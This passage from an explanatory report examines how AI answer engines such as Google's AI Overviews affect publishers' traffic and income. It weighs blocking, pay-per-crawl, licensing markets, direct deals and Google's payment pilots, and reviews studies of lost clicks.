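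Google says that the remaining visits are worth more to a website. The unnamed publisher, who refuses to be "paid with our own work", compares this to a thief taking the £1 coins from a pocket that also holds £10 notes. The average value of what is left goes up, but the owner is poorer. Similarly, when people with quick questions stop visiting, the remaining visitors look more engaged on average even if none of them has changed.

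Some objectors say they needn't prove any harm from competition. Impress' *Response to the Competition and Market Authority's (CMA) Consultation*, which a British press regulator wrote with four groups of independent and online publishers, argues that publishers own their content and that anyone who wants to use it must ask. Guardian Media Group's *GMG response* says that people may read the Guardian free for private purposes and search engines may index it to send it readers, but every other use needs a commercial licence. The courts will have to decide whether the law supports this position, but it is at least consistent, since making something free to read has never given others the right to resell it.

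Refusing does not necessarily end the competition, however. At a CMA meeting with publishers, one participant said that if a publisher opted out, Google could use a competitor's content (CMA's *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary*). Impress and its partners say the same, and conclude that opting out means "being displaced by competitors" who stay in. If the recipe site withdraws its advice on boiled eggs, an answer engine can draw on thousands of other pages with the same cooking times, so the site loses its link while the answer hardly changes.

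A publisher with exclusive reporting has more power, but another site can soon retell the story and leave that version open to AI. Impress reports that publishers already see repackaged versions of their exclusives rank above the originals in ordinary search.

Refusal may also harm the public. *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI* (McKay and Spina, 2026) points out that sites containing misinformation are much less likely to ban AI crawlers. As reliable sites block crawlers, AI answers may depend more on unreliable ones. McKay and Spina don't blame publishers for this, since the loss of visits drives them to block.

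The complaint about unfairness is valid wherever an AI answer replaces a visit. But it justifies refusal only for publishers whose content an AI company can't easily get elsewhere. It also justifies blocking more than milder steps such as not offering a Markdown copy, because an AI company can still use the ordinary web page in a competing product.

### Publishers lose contact with readers and control of their words

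A reader who gets a publisher's work through an AI answer may not notice the publisher's name and doesn't see its newsletter form or other articles. The publisher didn't write the answer and can't correct it, yet readers may blame it for mistakes. The lost contact and damaged reputation could both reduce the publisher's readership later, even if that one visit would have earned it almost nothing.

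Adam Gallagher, founder of the recipe site Inspired Taste, discussed AI versions of recipes in NPR's *Adam Gallagher of food blog Inspired Taste discusses the dangers of AI-recipe slop* (January 2026). If an AI answer combines the oven temperature from one cake recipe with the tin size from another, the cake may burn. A cook who saw a link to Gallagher's site beside the answer might well blame him.

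The unnamed publisher supports this fear with a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, which found significant problems in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. When an assistant made a mistake, people blamed the source 42% of the time. Models have improved since the study, so the share of faulty answers may now be lower, but the tendency to blame the source probably doesn't depend on the model.

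Guardian Media Group says that its only way to challenge an AI Overview is to click a thumbs-down button, and that Google considers those clicks in aggregate. The Guardian wants its logo in the answer, with a link to the specific article at the point where the answer uses it. It also wants information about how its articles perform inside AI answers, where it has nothing comparable to Ophan, the tool it built to show its staff in detail how each article is performing.

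Publishers can sometimes get this control by supplying AI companies instead of refusing them. The unnamed publisher has agreements with several, and sends them a copy of its content without the articles and pictures it has no right to license, so they don't need to crawl its site. One of these partners reports how often each page appeared in each type of answer and how often people clicked. As a result, the publisher knows far more about how that partner uses its work than about how Google does.

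WebMCP offers a different kind of control. Chrome for Developers (2026) says that WebMCP tools run visibly on the site's own page, which keeps the site's brand and design. Cloudflare's *Give any website a WebMCP interface* contrasts this with crawlers that copy content to a server and often give the site little traffic or credit. The benefit is clearest on sites where users want to do something, such as book a table. *WebMCP and the citation paradox* warns that the tools may make zero-click use worse for sites whose income depends on citations.

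This is a strong argument against publishing Markdown copies for anyone to take, because those copies drop the publisher's design and come with no conditions. It is not an argument against supplying the same text under a contract that covers links and corrections. Blocking keeps a publisher's words out of some answers, but an answer engine can still describe the publisher's work, perhaps less accurately, from what other sites have written about it.

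### Free access weakens a later claim to payment

The last argument is that refusing gives publishers bargaining power. AI companies need good content, and some already pay for it, but they have little reason to buy what they can take for free. A publisher that wants payment should therefore withhold its work until a company makes an offer. The owner of Travel Lemming tells other site owners that they will "lack negotiating leverage" as long as AI bots can get their work for free.

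AI companies have given publishers some reason to think this. Guardian Media Group quotes Roxanne Carter, a Google manager, who told a House of Lords committee that when Google trains AI on content freely available on the open web, "we do not believe that we should license". The unnamed publisher says that when it asks companies that run web crawlers for payment, they ask why they should pay when Google gets the same material for free.

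People Inc. is the best-known example of refusal leading to talks. It began blocking AI crawlers through Cloudflare in early July 2025, and afterwards "phones started to ring", Vogel says in Flashes & Flames' *Neil Vogel on why Google must change on AI* (2025). Business Today reported that by September several large AI companies had opened talks but none had signed a contract. The unnamed publisher told the CMA that many deals had followed since then and that blocking had caused them. The timing fits that claim, but demand for content was growing anyway, and People Inc. had signed its agreement with OpenAI before it began blocking.

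Refusal may also help in court. In *Your opt-innie wants to talk to your opt-outtie*, the web designer Jeffrey Zeldman (2025) expects large AI companies to ignore opt-out notices but recommends posting them anyway, because a company that scrapes a site against its owner's stated wishes may lose a later lawsuit. Jacob Salamon of Trusted Media Brands, which publishes Reader's Digest, applies the same reasoning to the company's blocks and published rates. Salamon told Digiday that if a court or a settlement favours publishers, the company can show that it had set a price and that AI companies bypassed its blocks. These are hopes rather than court rulings, but posting a notice in robots.txt takes almost no effort.

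A reader of Travel Lemming objected in a comment, "This works if everyone does it, but sadly not everyone will." A small site that blocks alone gives up its links, while AI companies keep using everyone else's pages. The owner replied that blocking would work if enough publishers joined in for Google to feel a need to negotiate, and that "trading 1% traffic now for all my bargaining chips" was a bad deal. Blocking is a reasonable bet for a publisher who expects to be paid eventually. But a site that few AI companies would ever pay for has no bargaining power to protect, so even 1% of its traffic may be worth more than holding out.

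The bargaining argument is therefore strongest for large publishers with distinctive work, and for groups of smaller ones that act together. It depends on blocks that also stop services like Exa, which can supply an AI company with pages its own crawler can't reach. Publishers that hope to sell access still have reason to make clean copies of their articles, because these are worth more to a buyer than pages full of menus and advertisements.

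## The case for charging AI companies for access

Charging for access lets a publisher admit the AI systems that pay instead of keeping them all out. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) said site owners had two choices, leaving "the front door wide open" or building a walled garden, and offered charging as a third.

Supporters argue that AI companies need accurate, recent text, and that charging for it could replace some of the income publishers used to get from visits. Cloudflare argued in July 2025 that traffic was always a poor measure of what content is worth, and that original work is valuable because it fills gaps in an AI system's knowledge. Roger Lynch, who runs the magazine company Condé Nast, said in Cloudflare's press announcement that blocking AI crawlers would open the way for AI companies to seek permission and form partnerships with publishers.

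### One paid request, from identification to settlement

A web server answers every request with a three-digit status code, such as 200 when it sends the page or 404 when it can't find it. Code 402, "Payment Required", dates from the 1990s, but hardly anyone used it until Cloudflare built pay per crawl around it.

Suppose the recipe site charges crawlers one cent a page, the price in the sample requests in Cloudflare's *Crawl pages*. A paid request then works like this:

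1. The site owner sets one price for the whole site and chooses whether to admit each crawler free, charge it or block it. The owner and the AI company both set up payment details with Cloudflare.
2. The AI company creates two matching cryptographic keys. It publishes one, keeps the other secret, and registers the crawler with Cloudflare. The crawler signs its requests with the secret key, and Cloudflare checks the signatures against the published one. An impostor can copy the crawler's name but not its signature.
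3. The crawler asks for the page on boiled eggs. Cloudflare withholds the page and returns code 402 with the price.
4. If the price is acceptable, the crawler repeats the request and states the amount it agrees to pay.
5. Cloudflare sends the page with code 200, confirms the charge and records it.
6. Cloudflare adds up the recorded charges, bills the AI company and pays the site.

Without the signatures, steps 3 to 5 look roughly like this:

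```
402 Payment Required
crawler-price: USD 0.01

GET /eggs
crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01

200 OK
crawler-charged: USD 0.01
```

A crawler can avoid the initial refusal by including a maximum price in its first request. If it offers up to five cents and the site charges one cent for the egg page, it gets the page immediately and pays one cent. If the site charges ten cents, it gets a 402 response instead.

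The one-cent price is an example, not a market rate. At launch, each site could set only a single price, so a newspaper had to charge as much for a weather report as for a six-month investigation.

Cloudflare has since extended the idea to AI agents. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) describes a service that charges for any web page, dataset or MCP tool on Cloudflare's network. Agents pay through x402, an open protocol named after the status code, using stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. An agent with a small budget could buy a single article while working on a user's question. According to *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026), the gateway was still in a closed beta in October.

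### Crawlers that can't be charged

Cloudflare's pay per crawl can bill only registered crawlers. An unregistered crawler that requests a priced page gets a 402 ("Payment Required") response and no content, which Cloudflare says has the same effect as a block. A crawler disguised as a person's browser may get the page free, so the income depends on how well the site can detect bots.

Google is the company whose AI answers worry publishers most, and also the riskiest one for them to charge for crawling. Googlebot identifies itself openly, but a site that demanded payment from it would risk its place in Google's results, as would a site that blocked it. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, put Google's share of referral traffic at about 88%, and report that crawlers with mixed purposes make up over 36% of the crawler activity Cloudflare can classify. The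 Next Web (2026) notes that Microsoft's and Apple's crawlers pose the same dilemma.

Charging could also close off parts of the web to people who can't pay. The Internet Governance Project's *Cloudflare declares content independence* (2025) calls Cloudflare's charging scheme a new phase of "data enclosure", comparing it to the fencing of common land, and examines how the company could profit as the intermediary. A fee that is trivial for OpenAI might stop a university researcher. Site owners can reduce that harm by letting chosen crawlers in free, but each owner has to decide to do so.

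### Licence terms in a file

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a site publish its terms without joining Cloudflare. Its founders, including Eckart Walther, who co-created the RSS format for news feeds, launched it in September 2025. The site adds a line to robots.txt with the address of a machine-readable licence file. The file states which uses the owner permits, such as training or grounding, and on what terms. The owner can offer the content free, ask for credit, or charge by subscription, per crawl or per answer.

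RSL lets a site state its terms, including any price, but does not enforce them. A crawler that ignores robots.txt can ignore the licence file too, so a site that wants to enforce its terms also needs a server that refuses crawlers without a licence. The standard lets a crawler obtain a digital token as proof of its licence and show it with each request.

The founders also set up the RSL Collective, a non-profit that negotiates on behalf of its members. They modelled it on the societies that collect royalties for songwriters, who could never sign a contract with every bar that plays their music. A travel writer would likewise struggle to negotiate with every AI company. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium were among the first supporters, but at launch no large AI company had agreed to follow the terms.

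### Marketplaces

TollBit runs a marketplace where publishers sell AI companies access to their pages. Each publisher sets its own prices, and can charge different amounts for summarising an article and for reproducing it in full. TollBit sends the bots it detects to a separate address where they have to pay. An AI company with an account requests a page there and receives the text.

Microsoft opened its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026, with People Inc., Condé Nast and the Associated Press among the sellers. Publishers set their terms, AI developers choose what to license, and both sides see reports of how much content the buyer used. Microsoft was the first customer, for its Copilot assistant. Neil Vogel of People Inc. has compared the marketplace to ordering à la carte, and his company's earlier licence with OpenAI to an all-you-can-eat meal.

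These markets save small publishers the cost of negotiating, but they can't create demand for their pages. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that buyers and sellers still struggle to find each other and that nobody has settled how to value content. Their admission deserves some weight because they write for Cloudflare, which wants to run this market.

### Direct licences and what they pay

The largest known payments come from contracts negotiated between one publisher and one AI company. A contract can cover past articles for training, new ones for grounding, a direct feed of text, and rules about credit and links. ContentGrip's *Google is now courting news publishers for AI training* lists Condé Nast, Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.) and The Atlantic among OpenAI's partners. The AI search company Perplexity signed the Los Angeles Times and The Independent to a programme that offers publishers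 visibility in its answers and a chance to earn from traffic.

Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. Most of the amounts are secret, but the press has reported a few:

| Publisher and AI company | Reported payment | Rough share of the publisher's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Could exceed $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology | 0.5% |
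| Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI, 2024 | At least $16 million a year | 0.9% |
| The New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | 0.8% to 1% |

The first and third figures come from the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, and the second from Adweek. Each share is the payment as a percentage of the publisher's total revenue in 2024. The shares understate the effect on profit, because an archive costs little to license once the journalists have written it. Even so, these are among the biggest publishers in the English-speaking world, and none of the three licences brings in much more than 1% of its publisher's revenue. Weiss and colleagues conclude that licensing is unlikely to replace all the income publishers are losing from referrals, advertising and shopping commissions.

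Smaller sites seldom get such contracts, and bargaining power is only part of the reason. Copyright protects the way a writer expresses something but not the underlying facts, so nobody can own the cooking time of an egg, and an AI company can take it from another site if the recipe site charges too much. Exclusive reporting is easier to sell, at least while it is new. (Whether AI companies owe payment for text they have already copied is a separate matter, which is now before the courts.)

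Google makes a similar distinction in a policy paper quoted by Press Gazette, saying that deals for "specialised, non-public" content are the most likely to last. Google has an interest in this view because it doesn't pay for most of the public web content it reads, but the commercial reasoning is sound.

### From paying for fetches to paying for use

Fetches are easy to count, but their number has little to do with how useful a page is. Conroy points out in *Making AI search smarter* that a company may crawl a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or crawl it repeatedly and never use it. If an answer engine stores the egg page after one crawl and uses it in a thousand answers, the recipe site earns one cent.

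Repeat visits could bring in more money, but AI companies are trying to make fewer of them. Conroy reports that more than half of well-behaved bots' crawling goes to pages that haven't changed. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*, reports that Cloudflare's chief executive said in November that OpenAI now pays for hints that tell its crawler when pages change. These hints save both sides money on hosting and computing, but they also leave sites that charge per crawl with fewer crawls to sell.

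Cloudflare is therefore turning pay per crawl into Pay Per Use, which went into beta on 30 September 2026. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) explains that AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles the bills and payouts. Cloudflare had named two partners in July, both much smaller than OpenAI or Google. Ceramic.ai, which runs an AI search service, pays publishers when their pages appear in its search results and tells them which queries led there and how high the pages ranked. You.com, another AI search company, is testing a system that lets agents buy individual pieces of premium content as they need them.

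Weiss and colleagues say that nearly 80% of leading AI companies use Cloudflare, but that figure counts companies that use its network, not companies that pay publishers through it.

Paying publishers when an AI answer uses their pages rewards helpful pages better than paying them for crawls, but use is harder to check. A publisher can count crawler visits in its own server logs, but the answers appear on the AI company's service, so the publisher has to trust the company's count unless the contract allows an audit.

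Counting appearances doesn't settle how to divide the money for one answer among its sources. Suppose an answer about eggs draws on five pages that all give the same cooking times. Removing any one page wouldn't change the answer, so a rule that pays each page for the difference its removal would make pays all five nothing, even though the system needed at least one of them.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, can divide the payment in such cases. It is the average of what each page adds when the pages arrive one at a time, taken over every possible order. Here the first page to arrive supplies the whole answer and the other four add nothing. Each page comes first in a fifth of the orders, so each earns a fifth of the payment. If only one page explained why the shells stick, it would also earn the full value of that explanation.

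The rule is fair in a clear sense, but applying it exactly takes a lot of computation. Five pages can form 32 combinations, counting the empty one, and the company would have to generate and score an answer for each. Twenty pages can form more than a million. The result also depends on which pages the system retrieved, and with thousands of similar egg recipes on the web, the choice of five may be close to arbitrary. Any scheme that covers billions of answers will have to use an estimate that takes less computation, and the AI company will usually make that estimate.

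### Google's News AI pilot

Google runs two payment programmes that people often confuse. The larger one, the News AI pilot, is a set of commercial agreements with news organisations. Google pays these organisations for extra rights to their content and for special ways of delivering it, and they help Google test new features.

*Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* (Stein and Zaidi, 2025) announced the pilot in December 2025. The first partners included Der Spiegel, El País, The Guardian and The Washington Post. Google began testing AI-written overviews of articles on the participants' Google News pages, as well as audio briefings, and promised credit and links in both. A few weeks later, The Guardian's owner was asking Britain's competition regulator for stricter limits on Google's AI search, so Google's payment for one use of its journalism evidently had not settled its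 complaint about another.

The pilot had more than 200 publications by June 2026, according to Erickson in *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*. In October, Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026) announced that the figure had passed 400. Both figures are counts of publications, and one publisher may own dozens. CNN, the Financial Times and Axios joined in October. BNN Bloomberg's *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google's AI news program* (2026), a Reuters report, says that nobody disclosed the financial terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the agreements pay more or less than OpenAI's.

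Google also has older schemes for paying news publishers. Erickson says the company pays more than 5,500 European publications to show longer previews of their articles in Search, including in its AI features, and more than 2,800 partners in 33 countries through News Showcase. Adding these figures to the 400 could count some newspapers more than once.

### Google's AI contribution pilot

The second programme pays websites, including those outside news, according to how much they contribute to AI answers. Davies and Guaglione (2026) revealed the details on 14 September in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, and Google confirmed to them that it was running an early pilot. They found that Google had approached at least dozens of publishers, and that small and midsize ones were keener than large ones. Two weeks later, The Information's *Google Is Paying About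 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reported that roughly 100 were being paid.

A site joins through Search Console, Google's free service for showing owners how their pages perform in search, and can then earn money from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini chatbot. The help document quoted in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026) limits payment to content that "contributes significantly" while the model is generating a response. The site earns nothing if Google uses its page only to confirm a fact afterwards, or adds a link to it once the answer exists, so a publisher that sees its link in an AI Overview may not be paid.

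The payments vary widely. People familiar with the programme told The Information that one early participant earns more than $1 million a year. Another publisher had made $50,000 to $60,000 in a few months, and some smaller sites had made less than $1,000 over several months. For several small and midsize sites, the payments came to less than 0.1 percent of their advertising revenue. Schwartz's headline applies that percentage to all 100 publishers, but The Information reported it only for those sites.

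Participants see a monthly total but not how Google calculated it. Some told The Information that the total rises and falls for no reason they can identify. An executive quoted in Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026) called the system "quite black box". Google may have good reason to hide some of the formula, since sites would write pages to exploit it. But it could still publish how many answers each page contributed to.

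Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the pilot looked like a "legal fig leaf", a small payment that lets Google say it compensates publishers. One participant was more hopeful and thought paying publishers directly set a useful precedent. The precedent is limited, though, because Google pays publishers for helping to generate particular answers. That is consistent with a Google manager's statement to the House of Lords that the company shouldn't have to license freely available pages for training.

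The pilot does reach websites that would never get a contract from OpenAI, and joining requires little of them. Some participants use it mainly to learn which of their pages are useful to Google's AI. Publishers can leave at any time, but they can't negotiate the rate. To keep their pages out of Google's AI answers, they have to use separate controls.

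## Google's case that AI search still serves websites

Google pays some websites for their part in its AI answers, but its main reply to publishers is that Search still sends them plenty of readers. Reid (2025), who heads Google Search, made this case in August in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, writing that the total number of unpaid clicks from Search to websites had been "relatively stable" over the past year and that their average quality had risen. Reid argued that reports of steep falls often relied on flawed methods, isolated examples, or losses from before the AI features arrived.

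According to Reid, AI changes which searches end in a click. Someone who wants the date of the next full moon may stop at the answer, as people already did when Google showed sports scores on its results page. But someone choosing a camera may read the AI answer for an overview and then open a detailed review. Reid also says that people now search more often, ask longer questions and see more links.

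Nick Fox, another senior Google executive, said on a podcast in 2025 that "from our point of view the web is thriving". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Questions AI Overview Click Studies & Says Web Is Thriving* (2025) reports that Fox cited a 45% increase in the amount of content on the web as evidence. Fox also thought a paragraph or two was unlikely to replace a full, well-researched article. However, websites' readership and income may not have grown along with the amount of content.

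A few months later, Google told a court that "the open web is already in rapid decline", according to Fortune (2025). Google was fighting a break-up of its advertising business, which it said would hurt publishers that rely on display ads. The two statements could both be accurate, since Fox was talking about content and the lawyers were talking about advertising, but many publishers depend on advertising income.

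By late 2026 Reid was more specific about which sites lose traffic. *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a November interview in which Reid said that people "want AI and the web". Reid said a page built to tell you the time zone in Japan is no longer very useful, but someone who used to spend an hour a week on fashion blogs still wants other people's opinions. *Google Says AI Visibility Hinges On Content People Actually Want To Read* (Montti, 2026) reports Reid's advice to publishers losing traffic, which is to write what people want to read. Google and its critics therefore agree that pages answering simple factual questions, such as how long to boil an egg, will lose visits, but they disagree about how much of the web consists of such pages.

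### What counts as a quality click

Google defines a quality click as one where the user doesn't quickly click back, since a quick return usually means the page wasn't interesting. In Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Reid says AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, takes a quick fact and leaves.

Those visits still have value to a site that sells advertising. A cook who checks the time for a soft yolk and returns to Google has seen the recipe site's ads, and may have earned it the usual two cents. If the cook closes the browser instead of returning to Google, Google might count the same visit as a quality click. Reid did not say how quickly a user has to return for a click not to count as one.

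One of Reid's two claims about quality, that the average rose, is weak evidence of any benefit. The publisher who compared Google to a coin thief told Britain's competition regulator that an average also rises when only the least valuable visits disappear.

The claim that Google sends "slightly more quality clicks" than a year earlier is stronger, because losing quick visits can't raise the number of longer ones. If it is right, the readers most likely to subscribe are still arriving. But Google has not published the count, and *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment that found no measurable difference in bounce rates or time on site between clicks made with and without AI summaries.

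### The figures Google has released

Reid gave no number for total clicks and no breakdown by country or type of site, and did not say whether clicks to YouTube, which Google owns, count as clicks to websites. Reid also compared the summer of 2025 with the summer of 2024, when Americans already had AI Overviews. If the feature cut clicks in its first weeks, both years' figures include that loss, so the comparison would not show it. The comparison is more informative for the many countries that got AI Overviews later.

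Google gave new figures in July 2026, when Fox wrote that Search sends websites billions of clicks a day and that its AI features alone send billions a week. Search Engine Journal's *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* (2026) objected that neither figure came with a baseline or a method. The figures are too vague to show whether AI features are a major source of visits. If "billions" means anything from two to nine, AI features could supply as little as 3% of Search's clicks (two billion a week out of 63 billion) or as much as 64% (nine billion out of 14 billion). Google was much more exact about its income that month, when Pichai told investors that revenue from Search and related advertising had grown 17% in a year.

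On 1 December 2026, Google began adding clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode to Search Console, giving site owners their own figures. Loew (2026) announced the change in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* and made a more precise claim than Reid or Fox had. Loew wrote that 50% of sites that appear in the AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall (quoted in Schwartz (2026), *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*).

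The other half must have an equal or lower rate. The claim also gives every site equal weight, so a hobbyist's blog counts as much as a national newspaper.

The first outside checks were less favourable to Google. In *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, Southern (2026) examined ten sites and found that their combined click-through rate from AI features was less than half their rate from web search. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, publishing consultant Wilson-Beales (2026) reports that Google's claim was untrue of most of the sites examined, but cautions that they aren't a fair sample of the web. Every one of these sites appeared in AI features more often in the later of the two periods compared, but the click-through rate fell on most of them.

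A second check complicates this. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages*, found that AI features had the lower rate across whole sites but the higher rate when the comparison covered the same pages, for every type of page except homepages. Both can be true if the mix of pages differs, as in this invented site:

| | Ordinary results | AI features |
|---|---|---|
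| Homepage | 400 clicks from 1,000 appearances (40%) | 20 clicks from 100 appearances (20%) |
| Articles | 180 clicks from 9,000 appearances (2%) | 297 clicks from 9,900 appearances (3%) |
| Whole site | 580 clicks from 10,000 appearances (5.8%) | 317 clicks from 10,000 appearances (3.2%) |

People who type a site's name into Google usually want its homepage and click on it, which raises the site's click rate in ordinary search. AI answers mostly link to articles, so the middle row is the relevant one for a publisher that wants readers for its articles. The AI features do better in that row.

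Even so, a high rate in that row doesn't prove that AI answers bring in extra readers, because Search Console can't show how many people would have clicked if Google had shown no AI answer. Wilson-Beales adds that some AI Overviews contain a row of news headlines called Top Stories, and that Google hasn't said whether clicks on those headlines count as AI clicks. If they do, much of a news site's AI rate may come from Top Stories, which is older than AI Overviews.

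### How an intermediary can create readers

A serious economic argument supports Google's case. People stop looking for something to read when the effort seems greater than the likely reward, so a service that makes searching easier leads to some reading that would not otherwise have happened. The service may also take some readers away from publishers, but publishers gain overall if it brings them more readers than it takes away.

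Reid applies this to AI search. PPC Land quotes Reid as saying that people leave "a whole bunch of curiosity" unexplored because they expect an answer to take too long to find. When asking becomes easier, they ask those questions. Small sites could benefit most. A search for "boiled eggs" tends to favour famous recipe sites, but a cook who types a long question about why eggs peel badly at high altitude might get a link to a blog written in the Andes that no short query would have found.

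Earlier research on news aggregators, which collect headlines and links from many publishers, supports Google's argument. Newspapers complained that Google News was benefiting from their work. If it had mainly taken readers from them, they should have gained visits whenever it carried less news. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reviews studies of two occasions when Google News carried less news.

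When Google News dropped articles from the Associated Press, a news agency, Chiou and Tucker (2017) found that traffic to other publishers fell, probably because people who came for the agency's stories also opened other publishers' links. Google News later closed in Spain after a law there required aggregators to pay for extracts. Calzada and Gil (2020) and Athey and colleagues (2021) both found that Spanish publishers lost traffic as a result. In both cases, Google News had been sending publishers more readers than it took from them.

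### Sending readers on, or answering them

Google News showed a headline and perhaps a sentence or two. A reader who wanted the story had to open it, so when the aggregator made news easier to find, much of the extra reading took place on publishers' sites. An AI Overview also makes information easier to find, but the reader can read it without leaving Google, so people may ask many more questions while visiting fewer websites. For this reason, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan conclude that the findings of the aggregator studies can't simply be extended to AI Overviews.

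Visits from search equal the number of searches multiplied by the average clicks per search. Aggregators led people to look for news more often, and people still had to click to get what they wanted. AI answers may increase the number of searches while reducing the clicks from each. If clicks per search fall by a fraction *d*, searches have to grow by *d*/(1 − *d*) to keep total clicks level. A 10% fall requires 11% more searches, a 25% fall requires 33% more, and a 50% fall requires 100% more.

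The research firm SparkToro estimated that 68% of Google searches in the United States ended without a click in early 2026, up from about 60% in 2024, according to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026). The share with at least one click therefore fell by about 19%, though the article also gives a fall of 22.9%. US searches would have to grow by 24% to 30% to offset that fall, whatever caused it. Pichai told investors in July that AI Overviews and AI Mode both increase the total number of searches, but he did not say by how much. If Google counts each follow-up question in AI Mode as a search, the total can also rise without anyone having a new reason to visit a website.

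Google has tried to increase clicks to websites by adding more links within the text of AI answers, along with previews of the websites they lead to. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*, reports another redesign in October and doubts that these efforts are working.

Some people who use ChatGPT, or another answer engine that didn't grow out of a search engine, would otherwise have searched on Google and clicked a result there. Every visit these services send to a website can still look like a gain because, unlike Google, they had no earlier search clicks to preserve. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite Padilla and colleagues (2025), who found that people who took up such chatbots did less traditional searching and visited smaller websites less.

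### How total clicks can hold while most publishers lose

Reid's "relatively stable" total and publishers' complaints can both be accurate, because Google adds up clicks across the whole web and each publisher sees only its own. Suppose 100 sites each get 1,000 clicks a month from Google. If 80 of them lose a quarter of their clicks and the other 20 double theirs, the 80 get 60,000 clicks between them and the 20 get 40,000. The total is still 100,000, even though four in five sites have lost a quarter of their traffic from Google.

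Reid wrote that some sites are losing traffic and others gaining it as people turn to forums, videos, podcasts and posts where they can hear first-hand accounts. Among written pages, Reid expects in-depth reviews and original analysis to do well. Part of this change in taste could have happened without AI, so removing AI Overviews would not necessarily bring back the readers a newspaper has lost to video.

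AI Overviews can also move readers between sites by changing which links people see. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that the feature reduced visits from search engines to English Wikipedia by about 5%. They contrast this with a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026), which found that comments and the number of people commenting rose in Reddit communities exposed to AI Overviews. Wikipedia already ranked near the top of ordinary results, so a summary placed above them could easily reduce its clicks. Reddit seldom ranked so high, but AI Overviews cite it often, following an agreement that gives Google access to its data. One study measured visits and the other measured commenting, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a site gains when AI answers make it more prominent than before and loses when they push it down the page.

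Growth in searches may not help the sites that lost visits either. If AI answers take visits from the recipe site's egg page and people use the time saved to ask about holidays, travel sites may gain what the recipe site has lost. Google's total would be the same, and the recipe site could do little about it other than cover different subjects.

### Google's objection to referral counts

Google also disputes how outsiders measure AI search's effect on websites. When the Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people clicked links less often on results pages with AI summaries, a Google spokesperson told MediaPost that Pew had used a "flawed methodology" and an unrepresentative set of searches. Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* criticizes Google for not saying what the flaws were or providing its own numbers.

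Google gave a similar response to the Wikipedia study. Southern (2026) reported in September, in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, that Google disputes the use of referrals as the measure.

Referral counts have weaknesses. They leave out people who see a site's name in an AI answer and type in its address a week later. A three-second visit counts the same as one that ends in a subscription. Wikipedia's public data also combine Google with other search engines, although Google has about 90% of the market.

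Despite these weaknesses, referrals are still a reasonable measure of the visits publishers say they are losing. Google defends itself with nearly the same measure. The billions of clicks that Fox and Pichai cite are visits through links on Google, counted when people leave Google instead of when they reach the website.

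## Do AI summaries reduce clicks to websites?

Google's AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where they appear. The best evidence comes from an experiment that hid the summaries from some people but not others. Most studies of ordinary browsing or of particular sites' traffic also find that visits fall, but their estimates range from 5% to more than 60%, partly because they measure different things. Some cover a single website, others cover only the top result, and some include searches that never showed an Overview.

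### An experiment that hid the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, report an experiment with American Chrome users in January and February 2026. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening survey and 1,065 entered the study. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine, Chrome as their only browser, and their desktop computer for more than paid surveys. The researchers checked each person's last 20 days of browsing history and turned away anyone who had hardly used Google. They also removed 19 people who worked as raters of Google's search results, because raters don't search like ordinary users.

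Each participant installed a browser extension, a small program that can change a web page before the user sees it. For two weeks it recorded their searches, clicks and scrolling. The researchers assigned participants at random to three groups:

- 396 people saw Google's results as usual, with an Overview whenever Google chose to show one.
- For 374 people, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
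- For 295 people, the extension sent every search to AI Mode.

Random assignment made the groups similar in age, past browsing and attitudes to AI, so if people who saw Overviews clicked less than people who didn't, the Overviews were almost certainly the reason. Participants also had little chance to adjust their behaviour to the study, since more than 95% of people in the first two groups said at the end that they had noticed no change in Google or weren't sure.

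### Clicks with and without an Overview

Google produced an Overview for about 41% of searches. PPC Land gives these results for those searches, from the version of the paper that the researchers revised in June 2026:

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no click to an outside website | 73% | 54% |

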